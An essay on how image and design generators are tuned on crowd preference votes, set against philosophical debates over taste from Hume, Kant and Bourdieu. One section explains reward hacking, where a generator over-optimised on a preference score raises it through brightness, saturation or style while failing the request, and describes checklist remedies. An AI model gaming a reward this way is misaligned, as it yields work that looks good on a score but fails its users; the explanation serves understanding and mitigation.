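# Who decides what is good when people design with AI: taste, control and authorship in models tuned on crowd preferences

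## How a design model learns what people prefer

Generative design tools turn a written request into a poster, an advertisement, a page layout or the code for an interface. Each tool contains a generator, a model that has learned from a very large collection of existing work which images or layouts go with which words. After this training, the generator can imitate dull work as readily as good work, so makers usually tune it to make some outputs more likely and others less. Much tuning relies on preference data, which records the choices people made between two or more designs. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most of the openly downloadable image generators on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between competing models' images, have gone through some form of this tuning. The people whose choices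 are used for tuning seldom have any connection to the designer's project, so the designer works with strangers' taste built into the tool. Whose taste ought to be there is a question of authority as well as engineering.

When a small theatre wants a poster for a winter play, the theatre is the client. It supplies a brief, which states what the poster is for, whom it should reach and how it should look or feel. A designer turns the brief into requests to an image model, picks among the results, revises them and is responsible for the final poster. The audience is everyone who might buy a ticket. Two other parties influence the poster without ever hearing of the play. Raters are the people whose choices between other images, perhaps a year earlier, were used to train or test the model. The model's maker is the company or laboratory that found the raters and decided how to use their answers.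 One person can hold several of these roles, as a café owner does when she designs her own menu.

### From a click to a score

The first step is to record people's choices, which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) did with a public web app in *Pick-a-Pic*. Visitors typed a request, saw two images, and either clicked the one they preferred or declared a tie. After a click, the app replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the visitor chose again. The app recorded the request, the two images and the answer each time. The researchers trained on 583,747 of these records from 4,375 people. Companies now collect far more. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the company behind LMArena, used about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators, after removing careless voters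 and poor requests.

Suppose a rater sees two theatre posters, a moody photograph and a flat drawing in two colours, and clicks the photograph. The record doesn't show why she chose it or how strongly she preferred it. To generalise from many such clicks, the maker fits a reward model, which takes any design and the request behind it and returns a score. Ban and colleagues started from a large model that handles both text and images and added a final layer that outputs a single number.

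The usual link between scores and votes is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a chance between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the chance that the rater picks A is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. For each recorded vote, training adjusts the reward model to make the rater's actual choice a little more probable. In the first example, a click on A leads to a small correction because the formula already gave it a 73% chance. A click on B would shift the scores in the opposite direction, and the correction would be nearly three times as large.

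The prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a stand-in built from comparisons, and recommends testing it on votes it has not seen instead of reading its scores as amounts of quality.

The formula also scores each design separately. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states the underlying assumption that a preference depends on the separate qualities of the two images and not on any interaction between them. This assumption suits design work poorly, because a poster that is striking by itself can be wrong beside the other two in a series. A single score also cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. And a figure of 73% could mean that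 everyone leans slightly towards the photograph, or that 73 people in 100 firmly want it while 27 firmly want the drawing.

PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained, scored 70.5% at predicting users' choices on new requests, with half credit for some ties. Random guessing scored 56.8%. Human judges, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, scored 68.0%, but they did not know what the user had been hoping for. Users' choices seem to depend in good part on their purpose, which the picture does not reveal.

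### From a score to a changed generator

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The generator makes a group of images for one request, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the generator towards images that scored above the group's average. If the scores are 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so images like the last become more likely and images like the first less likely. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to flow-matching models, the type behind many current image generators. Its training objective also includes a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the generator drifts from its starting point, and the maker chooses the penalty's weight. When Liu and colleagues left the penalty out while tuning towards PickScore, image quality held up but visual diversity collapsed.

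Direct preference optimisation tunes a generator without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues devised it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). An equation gives the best possible generator for a given reward model and penalty weight β, and it can be rearranged to give an output's score in terms of the generator. The score is β times the logarithm of the output's probability after tuning divided by its probability before, plus a term that is the same for every output to the same request. The shared term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Tuning can therefore work on the votes directly, by raising the probability of the chosen design relative to the rejected one. If β is 1 and tuning has doubled the probability of poster A and halved that of poster B, the formula predicts that 80% of raters would choose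 A. Image generators cannot easily compute such probabilities. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on a Chinese image generator, describes the usual substitute, which compares how accurately the model recovers each image from added noise.

By either route, the click on the moody photograph very slightly changes the generator's internal numbers. One click has almost no effect, but a great many in the same direction can change the default look, the style the generator produces when a request doesn't specify one. Ban and colleagues measured how the effect grows with the number of votes, tuning the generator with both the reward model and checks on whether images matched the request. With another AI model as the judge, the tuned generator beat the untuned version in 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 votes and 64.2% with about 5.6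 million. Human voters on the leaderboard also preferred the final tuned version, by 69 rating points, which corresponds to winning about six comparisons in ten.

### Where someone's taste enters

A maker who follows this path has to settle matters of taste at six points, whether or not anyone treats them as such.

Developers filter the training images before any raters are involved. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, Qwen-Image's developers removed pictures with poor composition or little visual appeal. For a later round of selected examples, they required images to be "clear, rich in detail, bright, and photorealistic". Woodcuts and most poster art of the last century fail that test. Some developers filter with an automatic score such as the LAION aesthetics predictor, but Lee, Millon and colleagues object in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that such filters can penalize deliberate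 blur as if it were a fault.

Pick-a-Pic recruited its raters through social media, and they judged images they had requested themselves. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images, and admitted as raters only people who gave the expected answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. The dataset therefore records the choices of a crowd screened for rough agreement with the artists.

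The wording of the question matters too. Mannering and colleagues note that Pick-a-Pic told people to click the image they personally preferred, while ImageRewardDB, another dataset, asked them to rank images by match to the request, fidelity and harmlessness. To test whether such differences change the answers, they asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, some by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants believed that every face was AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The analysis compared only the real photographs with each other, so that differences in image quality could not explain the result. Under both instructions people ranked the faces they found attractive higher, and the effect was stronger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). The study is small, so it is only modest evidence of the effect's size, but it suggests that a dataset's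 makers can shift the data by rewording the instructions.

Raters disagree, so the maker needs a rule for combining their answers into a crowd preference, a single ranking or score. *TIT-Score* (2025) uses 15 raters, who may also answer "tie". An image wins if it gets 10 votes, or if at least 8 raters choose a side and at least three quarters of those choose it. With seven votes for A, two for B and six ties, A wins even though fewer than half of the raters picked it. Other makers discard doubtful cases. Ma and colleagues trained on pairs from their hired raters only where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. LongCat-Image's developers had raters score images from 1 to 5 and dropped every 3 (*LongCat-Image Technical Report*, 2025). Both choices give cleaner data, but they also remove many of the designs that people disagree or have mixed feelings about, which may be the ones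 a designer most wants to know about.

Deciding how hard to optimise is also a decision about taste, because a reward model is only approximately right and a generator optimised hard enough will exploit its errors. Engineers call this reward hacking. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) attributes the weakness to combining many kinds of preference into one score, so a generator can raise its score through brightness, contrast, saturation or a pleasing style even if the image doesn't match the request. When Ban and colleagues tuned the generator FLUX.2 on their preference score alone, the score kept rising while the images stopped improving and then got worse. Even the best version from that run did only about as well as the untuned model, winning 50.7% of comparisons. A second generator, Ideogram 4, won only 26.6% after the same tuning. Their remedy adds two checklists for each request, one of things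 that should appear and one of things that should not, and a veto on known reward-hacking tricks. They weighted the preference score and the two checklists equally, which worked well in their tests but is still a judgement about how much beauty should count relative to following the request.

The last point comes after training, while the designer is using the tool. Many tools pass a request through a language model that rewrites it before the generator receives it. Under the official instructions for FLUX.2, which Ban and colleagues reproduce, the rewriter must preserve the subject and intent but add textures, materials, lighting, shadows and surroundings. Ideogram 4's equivalent is about 4,500 words long. A plain request for a poster for a winter play may reach the generator with a light source and a surface texture that neither the theatre nor the designer chose.

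### Measuring agreement among raters

Any case for following raters depends partly on how far they agree, and a bare percentage overstates it. Two people who tossed coins over pairs of designs would agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the raters agree fully, 0 means they agree as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less than that.

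Suppose two raters look at ten pairs of posters, each with one photograph and one drawing. They both choose the photograph in four pairs, both choose the drawing in four, and split on the other two, so observed disagreement is 0.2. Disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two choices drawn at random from all twenty, ten for photographs and ten for drawings, will differ. That is 2 × (10/20) × (10/19), or about 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53, or about 0.62.

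Now suppose the same raters agree on the photograph seven times, agree on the drawing once, and split on the other two pairs. They still agree on 80% of the pairs. But their choices now include sixteen photographs and four drawings, so two choices drawn at random differ only about 34% of the time, and alpha falls to about 0.41. Agreeing on a photograph is weaker evidence of shared taste when most choices are photographs anyway.

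Real studies show similar gaps. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three raters each compared the same 400 pairs of images. When two raters both picked a winner, they agreed 83.8% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, a measure closely related to alpha, was 0.49. Kappa is lower partly because it allows for chance agreement and partly because it counts ties as a third answer. Careless raters, a vague question or real differences in taste can all produce a low value, and the value alone is not enough to identify the cause.

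### What a model favours and what it ought to favour

Experiments can show what a tuned model favours. Mannering and colleagues took 100 images of faces, altered one of forty attributes at a time, and recorded how the scores from five preference-trained reward models changed. For four of the five, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute did, at between 0.49 and 0.68. The researchers then tuned two generators towards scores of this kind. The resulting faces were more attractive, as estimated by a separate model, and also younger and more feminine.

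More measurements of this kind will not settle whether a model ought to favour such faces. A cosmetics brand may want exactly those faces, while a charity for older people will want others. Mannering and colleagues had to take a position on this to offer a remedy. They propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the user asks for it, and they built an adjustment to enforce that rule. In one test, it cut the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. The adjustment therefore does most of what they intended, but the test cannot show that their rule is right. Someone who thinks the raters' votes should stand could accept every figure and still reject the adjustment, though they would also be taking a position, that the crowd ought to decide.

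## What it can mean to call a design good

When the director of the small theatre calls the finished poster good, she could mean that people like it, that it does its job of selling tickets, or that it fits the brief. She could also mean that it has aesthetic merit, so its look deserves admiration whether or not anyone admires it. These four often go together, which makes it easy to measure one and report it as another. A vote between two images is direct evidence only of liking, so using it as evidence of the other three requires an argument.

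### Four designs that pass one test and fail another

The Juicy Salif, a lemon squeezer by the French designer Philippe Starck, looks like a three-legged metal spider. It does its job badly because it has nothing to hold back the pips, but people like it. It has sold well since 1990, and many owners keep it on display.

Australian cigarette packets do their job because people dislike them. Since 2012 the law has required manufacturers to use a drab dark brown, which the government chose after researchers asked smokers which colours put them off.

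A design can also meet its brief and still fail in use. In 2000 the elections supervisor of Palm Beach County, Florida, made the type large for elderly voters by spreading the presidential candidates over two facing pages, with a single column of punch holes between them. Al Gore's name came second on the left-hand page, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan, whose name was on the right-hand page. In *The Butterfly Did It* (2001), Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimated that more than 2,000 Democrats voted for Buchanan by mistake.

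Massimo Vignelli's 1972 map of the New York subway has a strong claim to aesthetic merit. It drew the lines at a few angles and in clear colours, and it is in the Museum of Modern Art's collection. Many passengers disliked it because it distorted the city above ground, and the transit authority replaced it in 1979.

Even whether a design does its job can be disputed. The philosopher Glenn Parsons argues that what a designed object is depends on the purpose its designer planned. Gal, in *Is Generative AI in Aesthetics Really New?*, argues that the uses people find later are as genuine as the planned one, and cites a finding that only one paperclip in ten ever held papers together. If she is right, a Juicy Salif lemon squeezer does its job when people use it to start conversations at dinner.

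People can settle many disputes about the first three meanings by checking sales figures, counting errors or asking how the client reads the brief. There is no similar way to measure merit, and some people doubt that there is anything to measure.

### Hume's true judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume began *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) by granting the skeptics' main point, that beauty is not a quality in things. An opinion about the height of a hill can be wrong because we can check it against the hill, but a feeling refers to nothing outside itself. A thousand people can therefore have a thousand different feelings about one poem without any of them being mistaken about it.

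He expected every reader to agree that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with John Milton was as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife. When two works are close in quality, people say that all tastes are equal, but they forget this when the works are far apart.

To keep both points, Hume needed a reason to trust some feelings more than others. He argued that human minds are alike enough that certain qualities tend to please them. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. But haste, inexperience or prejudice can block the response, much as a fever spoils the palate. Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to show what an unspoiled palate can detect. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen try wine from a barrel and call it good, except that one tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until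 someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

Hume says a true judge has five qualities. Delicacy is the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. Practice comes from long acquaintance with one kind of art, and comparison from having seen many better and worse examples of it. The judge must also be free of prejudice and have good sense, meaning enough reasoning power to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. Hume defines the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of such judges.

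Two other points in the essay apply well to design, despite its examples from epic poetry. Hume held that every work has a purpose and that a critic should judge how well it achieves it. He also held that a critic of a speech must take the position of its intended audience. A true judge of the theatre's poster would therefore have to look at it as a likely ticket buyer. Hume also allowed for blameless disagreement. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age.

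Hume admitted that such judges are rare and hard to tell from pretenders, but he thought identifying them was a question of fact, to be argued like any other. His critics thought this reasoning was circular. As Peter Kivy set out the circle in 1967, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and people with the five marks are those who approve good works.

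Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, reviews the replies before adding his own. Jeffrey Wieand pointed out that the circle affects only our ability to identify the judges, who might still exist. Windsor answers that a standard nobody can locate is useless, and that we would have no reason to believe in it. James Noxon accepted the circle as accurate history, because connoisseurs preserve the great works and earn their standing by appreciating them. Even if that history is accurate, it does not justify the authority of some tastes, which is what Hume was trying to do. Kivy himself thought that we could check good sense and freedom from prejudice without mentioning art, and that delicacy would show up as general emotional sensitivity. Windsor doubts the claim about delicacy, since someone easily moved in life may still miss what is in a painting.

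Windsor's solution relies on time. If a work has pleased many peoples over many centuries, that is evidence of its quality independent of any panel of judges. Critics can draw rules from such works, and someone who uses a rule to make a doubter see a flaw he had missed has shown delicacy. The rule serves the same purpose as the key in the barrel. Windsor concedes that the test of time is unreliable, since Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-17th century and recovered only in the early 20th. He also finds Hume's universal taste too narrow and suggests separate "worlds" of shared taste with different qualifications for judges, noting that some dance music may be best appreciated by people who are not sober.

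Most commercial design is not used long enough to face the test of time. A poster for a winter play, for example, comes down in spring. A maker who wants good raters therefore has to certify them in some other way. Ma and colleagues admitted only people whose choices matched those of professional artists, which comes close to Kivy's circle. This raises the question of who chose the artists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* reports that many recent commentators see this kind of regress, in which somebody has to judge whether the judges are delicate enough, as Hume's real difficulty.

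### Why anyone else should care

Jerrold Levinson asked in *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002) why anyone else should care what the true judges like, even if such judges exist and have been found. A man who likes sentimental ballads already enjoys them, and it isn't obvious why he has a reason to change just because better-trained people enjoy different things.

Levinson's answer is that the judges can lead him to greater pleasures. Because they fully appreciate the works that have lasted, their liking for a new work is evidence that it will reward others who learn to see what is in it. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2010) contrasts this with Wieand's less comforting answer that we can do little to change our taste, and that we learn from the judges' verdicts whether it is good or bad.

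I find no difficulty in seeing why a designer would prefer Levinson's version, but it makes the judges' authority depend on a forecast.

The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the judges resemble everyone else. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* illustrates this with curves. The standard predicts well if people's capacity for enjoying a work clusters around one peak, but it tells any one person very little if that capacity varies widely. The same essay describes women with four types of colour receptor instead of three, who may see clashing patches where most people see one flat colour. Such a woman would surpass Sancho's kinsmen in delicacy, but her opinion of a poster could be a poor guide for everyone else.

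Levinson later worried that if everybody perfected their taste, they would all come to prefer the same things and lose what he calls their aesthetic personality. Alexander Nehamas calls a world of complete agreement a nightmare. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, is not convinced, arguing that if everyone sincerely loved the same things, every room and every song would be a delight. Levinson prefers to reply that people with perfected taste could still choose differently among works of equal value. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, doubts that such choices amount to a personality.

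Riggle's own objection is that improving a person's taste might weaken an attachment that matters more. The American painter Charles Burchfield loved the countryside around his home and wrote that he did not envy the Italians their skies. Training him to appreciate all skies at their proper value might have weakened that love. A client who is attached to her café's old hand-painted lettering could raise the same objection with a designer who has better taste.

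### Kant on liking and beauty

Immanuel Kant distinguished liking from merit by what a speaker claims. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he called a thing agreeable if it pleases the senses of a particular person. Someone who calls Canary wine agreeable should add "to me", and nobody who dislikes the wine is mistaken. Someone who calls a thing beautiful, however, claims that everyone ought to agree. Kant thought a person could make that claim only if their pleasure was disinterested, meaning that it did not depend on wanting to own, use or profit from the thing. A theatre manager's pleasure in a poster is not disinterested if it comes from expecting the poster to sell tickets.

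A speaker who says that others ought to agree is appealing to a shared capacity for judgement, which Kant treated as an ideal, so counting actual opinions cannot show whether they ought to. Even if every visitor to Pick-a-Pic clicked the same image, Kant could still say that they had only found it agreeable.

No one can decide for another person whether a design is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* quotes Kant as saying that he would stop his ears to reasons and arguments sooner than let critics' rules determine his judgement. He seems to ask for both universal agreement and complete independence, which are in tension. Celine Nguyen's *Why We Like Things* recounts how Hannah Arendt reconciled them. In Arendt's account, a person who judges imagines how others would respond and then tries to persuade them, but has no proof that could compel them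 to agree.

### Whose taste passes for everyone's

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that this supposedly universal taste belonged to a social class. For *Distinction* (1979), he drew on surveys of 1,217 people in France, who were asked, among other things, which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. People with more education were more likely to accept cabbages or tree bark and to dismiss a sunset as trite. Bourdieu concluded that taste reflects social position and helps maintain it, because knowing what to admire marks a person as belonging to the elite.

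Celine Nguyen finds this too jaded. She quotes the literary scholar Joshua Landy, who argues that other people cannot make our choices for us because there are too many of them, with too many different opinions. A pattern across classes also doesn't explain why any one person likes cabbages, or show whether her reasons are good. Bourdieu's claim is a stronger objection to Hume's joint verdict, because if the judges all come from one class and one kind of school, their agreement may reflect their schooling more than the quality of the work.

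Feminist philosophers criticize Kant on similar grounds. He wrote that women have a natural affinity for the beautiful and men for the sublime, which casts doubt on his view of what all rational people share. Carolyn Korsmeyer argues that standards for pleasure absorb the values of people who already have cultural standing, however hard the people who set them try to be neutral. Goree, Khoo and Crandall brought this dispute into computer science in *Correct for Whom?* (2023). Programs that score photographs often treat the average rating as the true quality and individual differences as noise, much as Kant attributed disagreement to personal interest. The researchers reasoned that average scores should predict everyone's choices about equally well if the Kantian view is right, but predict some people's choices better than others' if the feminist view is right.

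Goree and colleagues asked 165 people which photograph they enjoyed more in each of 100 pairs, using images that already had average scores from an earlier dataset. People could also report no clear preference. The earlier scores predicted 42.7% of answers on average, compared with about a third for guessing. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 28.75% to 57.5%, and for twelve people the scores did worse than guessing. Goree and colleagues took this as support for the feminist position.

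Chance accounts for much of that range. Each person's figure is based on 80 pairs, so if the scores suited everyone equally well, chance alone would produce a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 5.5 percentage points. Among 165 people, the lowest and highest figures would then be about 28% and 57%. For a trained model with almost the same average accuracy, the observed standard deviation was 6.5 points. Some real difference between people probably remains, but it is much smaller than the raw range suggests.

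Age, gender, race, education and first language did not significantly predict who would disagree with the old scores. This is weak evidence against Bourdieu, because most participants came through a university mailing list and the study could hardly test for class. A Kantian could also reply that the earlier raters scored each photograph's aesthetic quality, while these participants said which one they enjoyed, and enjoyment is what Kant called the agreeable.

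### Taking another person's word

Kant's refusal to listen to the critics has a modern version that is directly relevant to designers who rely on scores.

1. A person can judge that a thing is beautiful only if she has experienced it herself.
2. Hearing a verdict on it, or reading a score, is not experiencing it.
3. So nobody can reach an aesthetic judgement on another's word alone.
4. A reward model's score is a kind of report on what other people chose.
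5. So a designer who accepts a poster only because it scores well has not judged it to be beautiful.

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim named the opening premise the acquaintance principle in the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980), and allowed exceptions only within narrow limits. Lost works are a problem for the principle. It seems reasonable to believe that Sappho's lost poems were beautiful, as many readers do, though nobody alive has read them. A defender can make the weaker claim that testimony may justify this belief but cannot make someone appreciate the work. That would explain why it sounds odd to call a film beautiful and then admit to not having seen it.

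Criticism is a harder case for the principle. *Aesthetic Knowledge* contrasts the view that only direct experience gives aesthetic knowledge with the view that criticism does too, since critics explain how and why a work succeeds. A good critic of the theatre poster might point out that the title competes with the actor's face, and the designer can then check for herself. A score of 2.3 gives her nothing to look for. So even someone who thinks criticism can pass on aesthetic knowledge has grounds to deny that a score does.

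The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, a different writer from Celine Nguyen, explains the demand for independence in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020). People try to get their aesthetic judgements right, but what they value most is the activity of looking, interpreting and working it out. Someone doing a crossword wants the correct answers and still doesn't copy them from the back of the book. In medicine the correct answer is what matters, so a patient sensibly defers to a doctor. (His later idea of value capture, in which a simple score displaces a person's richer aims, is a separate worry.)

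This explanation fits a visitor to a gallery better than a designer at work. The theatre is paying for a poster, and the designer's enjoyment of working it out is at most a bonus. She also often has to rely on other people's judgment. If she is setting a sign in a script she cannot read, she needs someone who reads it to tell her whether it looks natural, and an adult designing a book for four-year-olds should not rely only on her own enjoyment of it. Most of what she needs to know is whether the audience will like the design, whether it works and whether it fits the brief, and the acquaintance principle does not apply to those questions.

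It does restrict what she can claim. She can report that the poster scored well, or that readers of the script approved the sign, but she cannot offer either report as her own judgement of merit. She also has to see what is wrong with a poster in order to revise it, and accepting someone else's verdict does not show her what to change. She can still learn from other people, as long as she then uses her taste herself. Celine Nguyen describes training her eye as a teenager by scrolling through images of posters, magazines and websites, so that when she began to design, the right typeface would come to mind as she needed it. Feedback from colleagues and mentors later refined her work.

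### The most wanted painting

Good can mean what most people like. Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid, two Soviet-born artists working in New York, took that idea literally. In December 1993 they had a polling firm ask 1,001 American adults about their favourite colours, subjects, sizes and styles. Blue was the favourite colour of 44%. People tended to prefer realistic outdoor scenes, and to like wild animals and famous figures.

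The artists then painted the results. *America's Most Wanted* (1994) is a landscape about the size of a dishwasher, with a blue lake and sky. George Washington stands on the grass near three young people in modern clothes and a pair of deer, while a hippopotamus wades in the lake. *America's Most Unwanted* is a small abstract picture of sharp-edged shapes. The artists repeated the exercise in more than ten other countries. Most of the wanted paintings were bluish landscapes, but the Dutch one was abstract.

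The critic Arthur Danto asked whether a painting could be the most wanted if nobody wanted it. He thought the real work of art was the poll, the pictures and the publicity together, and that the painting by itself was no great achievement. He also suggested that people everywhere liked such landscapes because calendars had made them familiar. Denis Dutton replied in *The Art Instinct* (2009) that the calendars' popularity needs explaining too. He proposed that people inherit a liking for open country with water and trees, where early humans could live well. Either explanation could be true of the landscape, but neither accounts for Washington and the hippopotamus in the painting.

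Those came from the pollsters' method of asking about one ingredient at a time. Most people can like each ingredient without most people liking the combination. If 60% of people like outdoor scenes, 60% like wild animals and 60% like famous figures, and the three tastes are unrelated, only about 22% like all three. Even those people may not want them in one picture. Preference datasets avoid this mistake because people judge whole images, although reward models still average over many people's choices.

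The paintings are therefore weaker evidence against majority taste than they seem. Someone who believes that a design is good if most people like it can still reject *America's Most Wanted*, because the poll never asked whether anyone liked the finished picture. A counterexample would have to be a bad design that most people like, or a good one that most people dislike. The brown cigarette packet comes closer, at least if "good" means doing a job well, because it would do its job less well if more people liked it.

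## The crowd: what an average of preferences contains

A company that tunes a generator need not believe that popularity makes a design good. It has a great many users, it cannot ask each of them about every image, and it has no obvious right to put its own taste above theirs. Following the crowd looks like the fair thing to do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many people will see or use what the generator makes.
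2. Each person's liking counts equally.
3. Something that many people share should serve the preference that comes from combining theirs.
4. A reward model trained on raters' choices measures that combined preference.
5. So the maker should tune the generator towards high scores from such a reward model.

One advantage of averaging many people's preferences is that it avoids Hume's problem of finding true judges, because nobody has to decide who qualifies. Averaging also cancels out moods and accidental clicks. And tuning on votes can produce images that other voters prefer, as Ban and colleagues found when they put their tuned generator on a public leaderboard.

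The opening claim is true of a generator but false of many designs. A popular image model may have millions of users, while a café menu has a few hundred readers. The theatre's poster has to win over people in one town, perhaps none of whom has ever rated an image. Everyone who passes a bus shelter sees the same poster, so somebody has to settle on one, but a generator can make a different poster for each client. Having many users is therefore a good reason to care about the default look, which people get when they don't ask for anything else, but a weaker reason to pull every output towards one score.

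Counting people equally can mean giving each person one vote or giving equal interests equal weight. A rater who picks the more elegant of two hospital signs never has to find the ward, while a patient who misreads the sign may miss an appointment. If each person has one vote, the patient's need counts for no more than the rater's passing preference, and in practice the patient seldom gets to vote. A defender of the crowd can appeal to equal interests instead, but would need better data than clicks, which don't record what anyone has at stake.

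### Three posters and two groups

Even with fair votes from the right people, somebody has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the theatre asks two groups to rate three posters out of 10. Group A loves ornament and group B loves plainness.

| | Ornate | Middling | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's rating | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Group B's rating | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Mean, equal groups | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean, 60% in group A | 5.8 | 6 | 4.2 |
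| Average share of pairwise votes, 60% in group A | 60% | 50% | 40% |

The middling poster is nobody's favourite, but it has the best mean rating when the groups are equal in size, and still does when group A makes up 60% of the raters. If the theatre instead asks those raters to choose between two posters at a time, everyone in group A picks the ornate one whenever it appears, and it beats each of the others by 60 to 40. The same tastes produce different winners, so the rule for combining them helps determine whose taste wins.

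Most reward models are trained on pairwise votes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters disagree for reasons the data don't record, Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by Borda count. Here, a poster's Borda count is its average share of the votes against the other posters, shown in the last row of the table. A standard reward model would therefore put the ornate poster first if raters saw each pairing equally often. If the groups were the same size, every pairing would tie and all three posters would get the same score. The votes don't record that group A finds the middling poster acceptable and the plain one dreadful.

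Tuning can then make a generator produce the majority's favourite almost every time, even when the majority is modest. Fitted to the 60/40 votes, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the three posters scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. According to the equation behind direct preference optimisation, the best generator makes each poster in proportion to its original probability times e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. If the generator originally made all three equally often, then with β at 1 it would now make the ornate poster 43% of the time and the plain one 25%. With β at 0.1, it would make the ornate poster 93% of the time and the plain one, which group B (40% of the raters) likes best, less than 1% of the time.

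A defender could ask for ratings and use the mean, which at least takes strength of feeling into account. But the mean assumes that one person's 9 is worth the same as another's. If group B ranked the posters in the same order but gave them 4, 5 and 6 instead of 1, 6 and 9, the ornate poster would have the best mean even with equal groups, at 6.5 against 5.5 for the middling one. Group B would have lost influence because its members used a narrower range of the scale.

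The middling poster is defensible in a shared corridor, where people can't avoid it and shouldn't have to look at something they hate. A theatre that needs 200 people to buy tickets may do better with a poster that some people love. Collecting more votes would not settle which rule the theatre should use, because that depends on what the poster is for.

### The raters behind the LAION predictor

The argument also holds only if a reward model's score reflects what people in general prefer. One of the most widely used aesthetic scores came from a much narrower group. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded the non-profit LAION in 2021 to create open datasets and models. He built the predictor that produces this score by estimating how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images, and Stability AI trained the first versions of its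 image generator Stable Diffusion on them. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) investigated how Schuhmann made the predictor and which images it scores highly.

He trained it on three sets of rated images:

- AVA supplied about 60% of the images. Computer scientists had scraped its photographs and votes from an online photography contest, and each image has about 210 votes on average.
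- Simulacra Aesthetic Captions supplied about 34%. These are AI-generated images with ratings from 294 enthusiasts, and the 50 most active people gave 87.4% of the ratings.
- LAION-Logos supplied the other 6%, with ratings from 18 volunteers.

The predictor averages over many people but weights them very unequally, because it learned one average score for each image, however many people rated it. A contest vote counted for about 1/210 of a score. The typical image in the enthusiasts' set, and in the logo set, has a single rating, so a logo rating usually counted for a whole score. Based on the average number of ratings per image, one logo rating had roughly 140 times the influence of one contest vote.

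The raters also answered different questions. The enthusiasts and volunteers rated how good an image was by itself, while the contest voters judged how well a photograph suited a theme, such as skyscapes. In AVA, themes with unpleasant moods, such as fear, drew lower scores, which could put a suitably bleak poster for a tragedy at a disadvantage. The photographs that voters disagreed about most tended to be unconventional. An average removes this disagreement, because a photograph that everyone rates 5 can get the same score as one that divides people between 1 and 9.

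Schuhmann made the remaining choices by eye. In a video, he said he chose a simple model "just from visual inspection" and that including each dataset once worked best to his own taste. He encouraged others to improve on his work. By January 2026, LAION had not released a replacement.

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, a common cut-off for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Two Japanese landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. No images from the Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian departments reached the cut-off, nor did any from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

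The researchers also scored 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia, most of them western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of these images but 73% of those that scored at least 6.5. Of 214 pictures by the French cityscape painter Édouard Cortès, 208 scored that high, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of 4,968 abstract paintings.

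They also found that images in LAION's own collection were more likely to reach 6.5 if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

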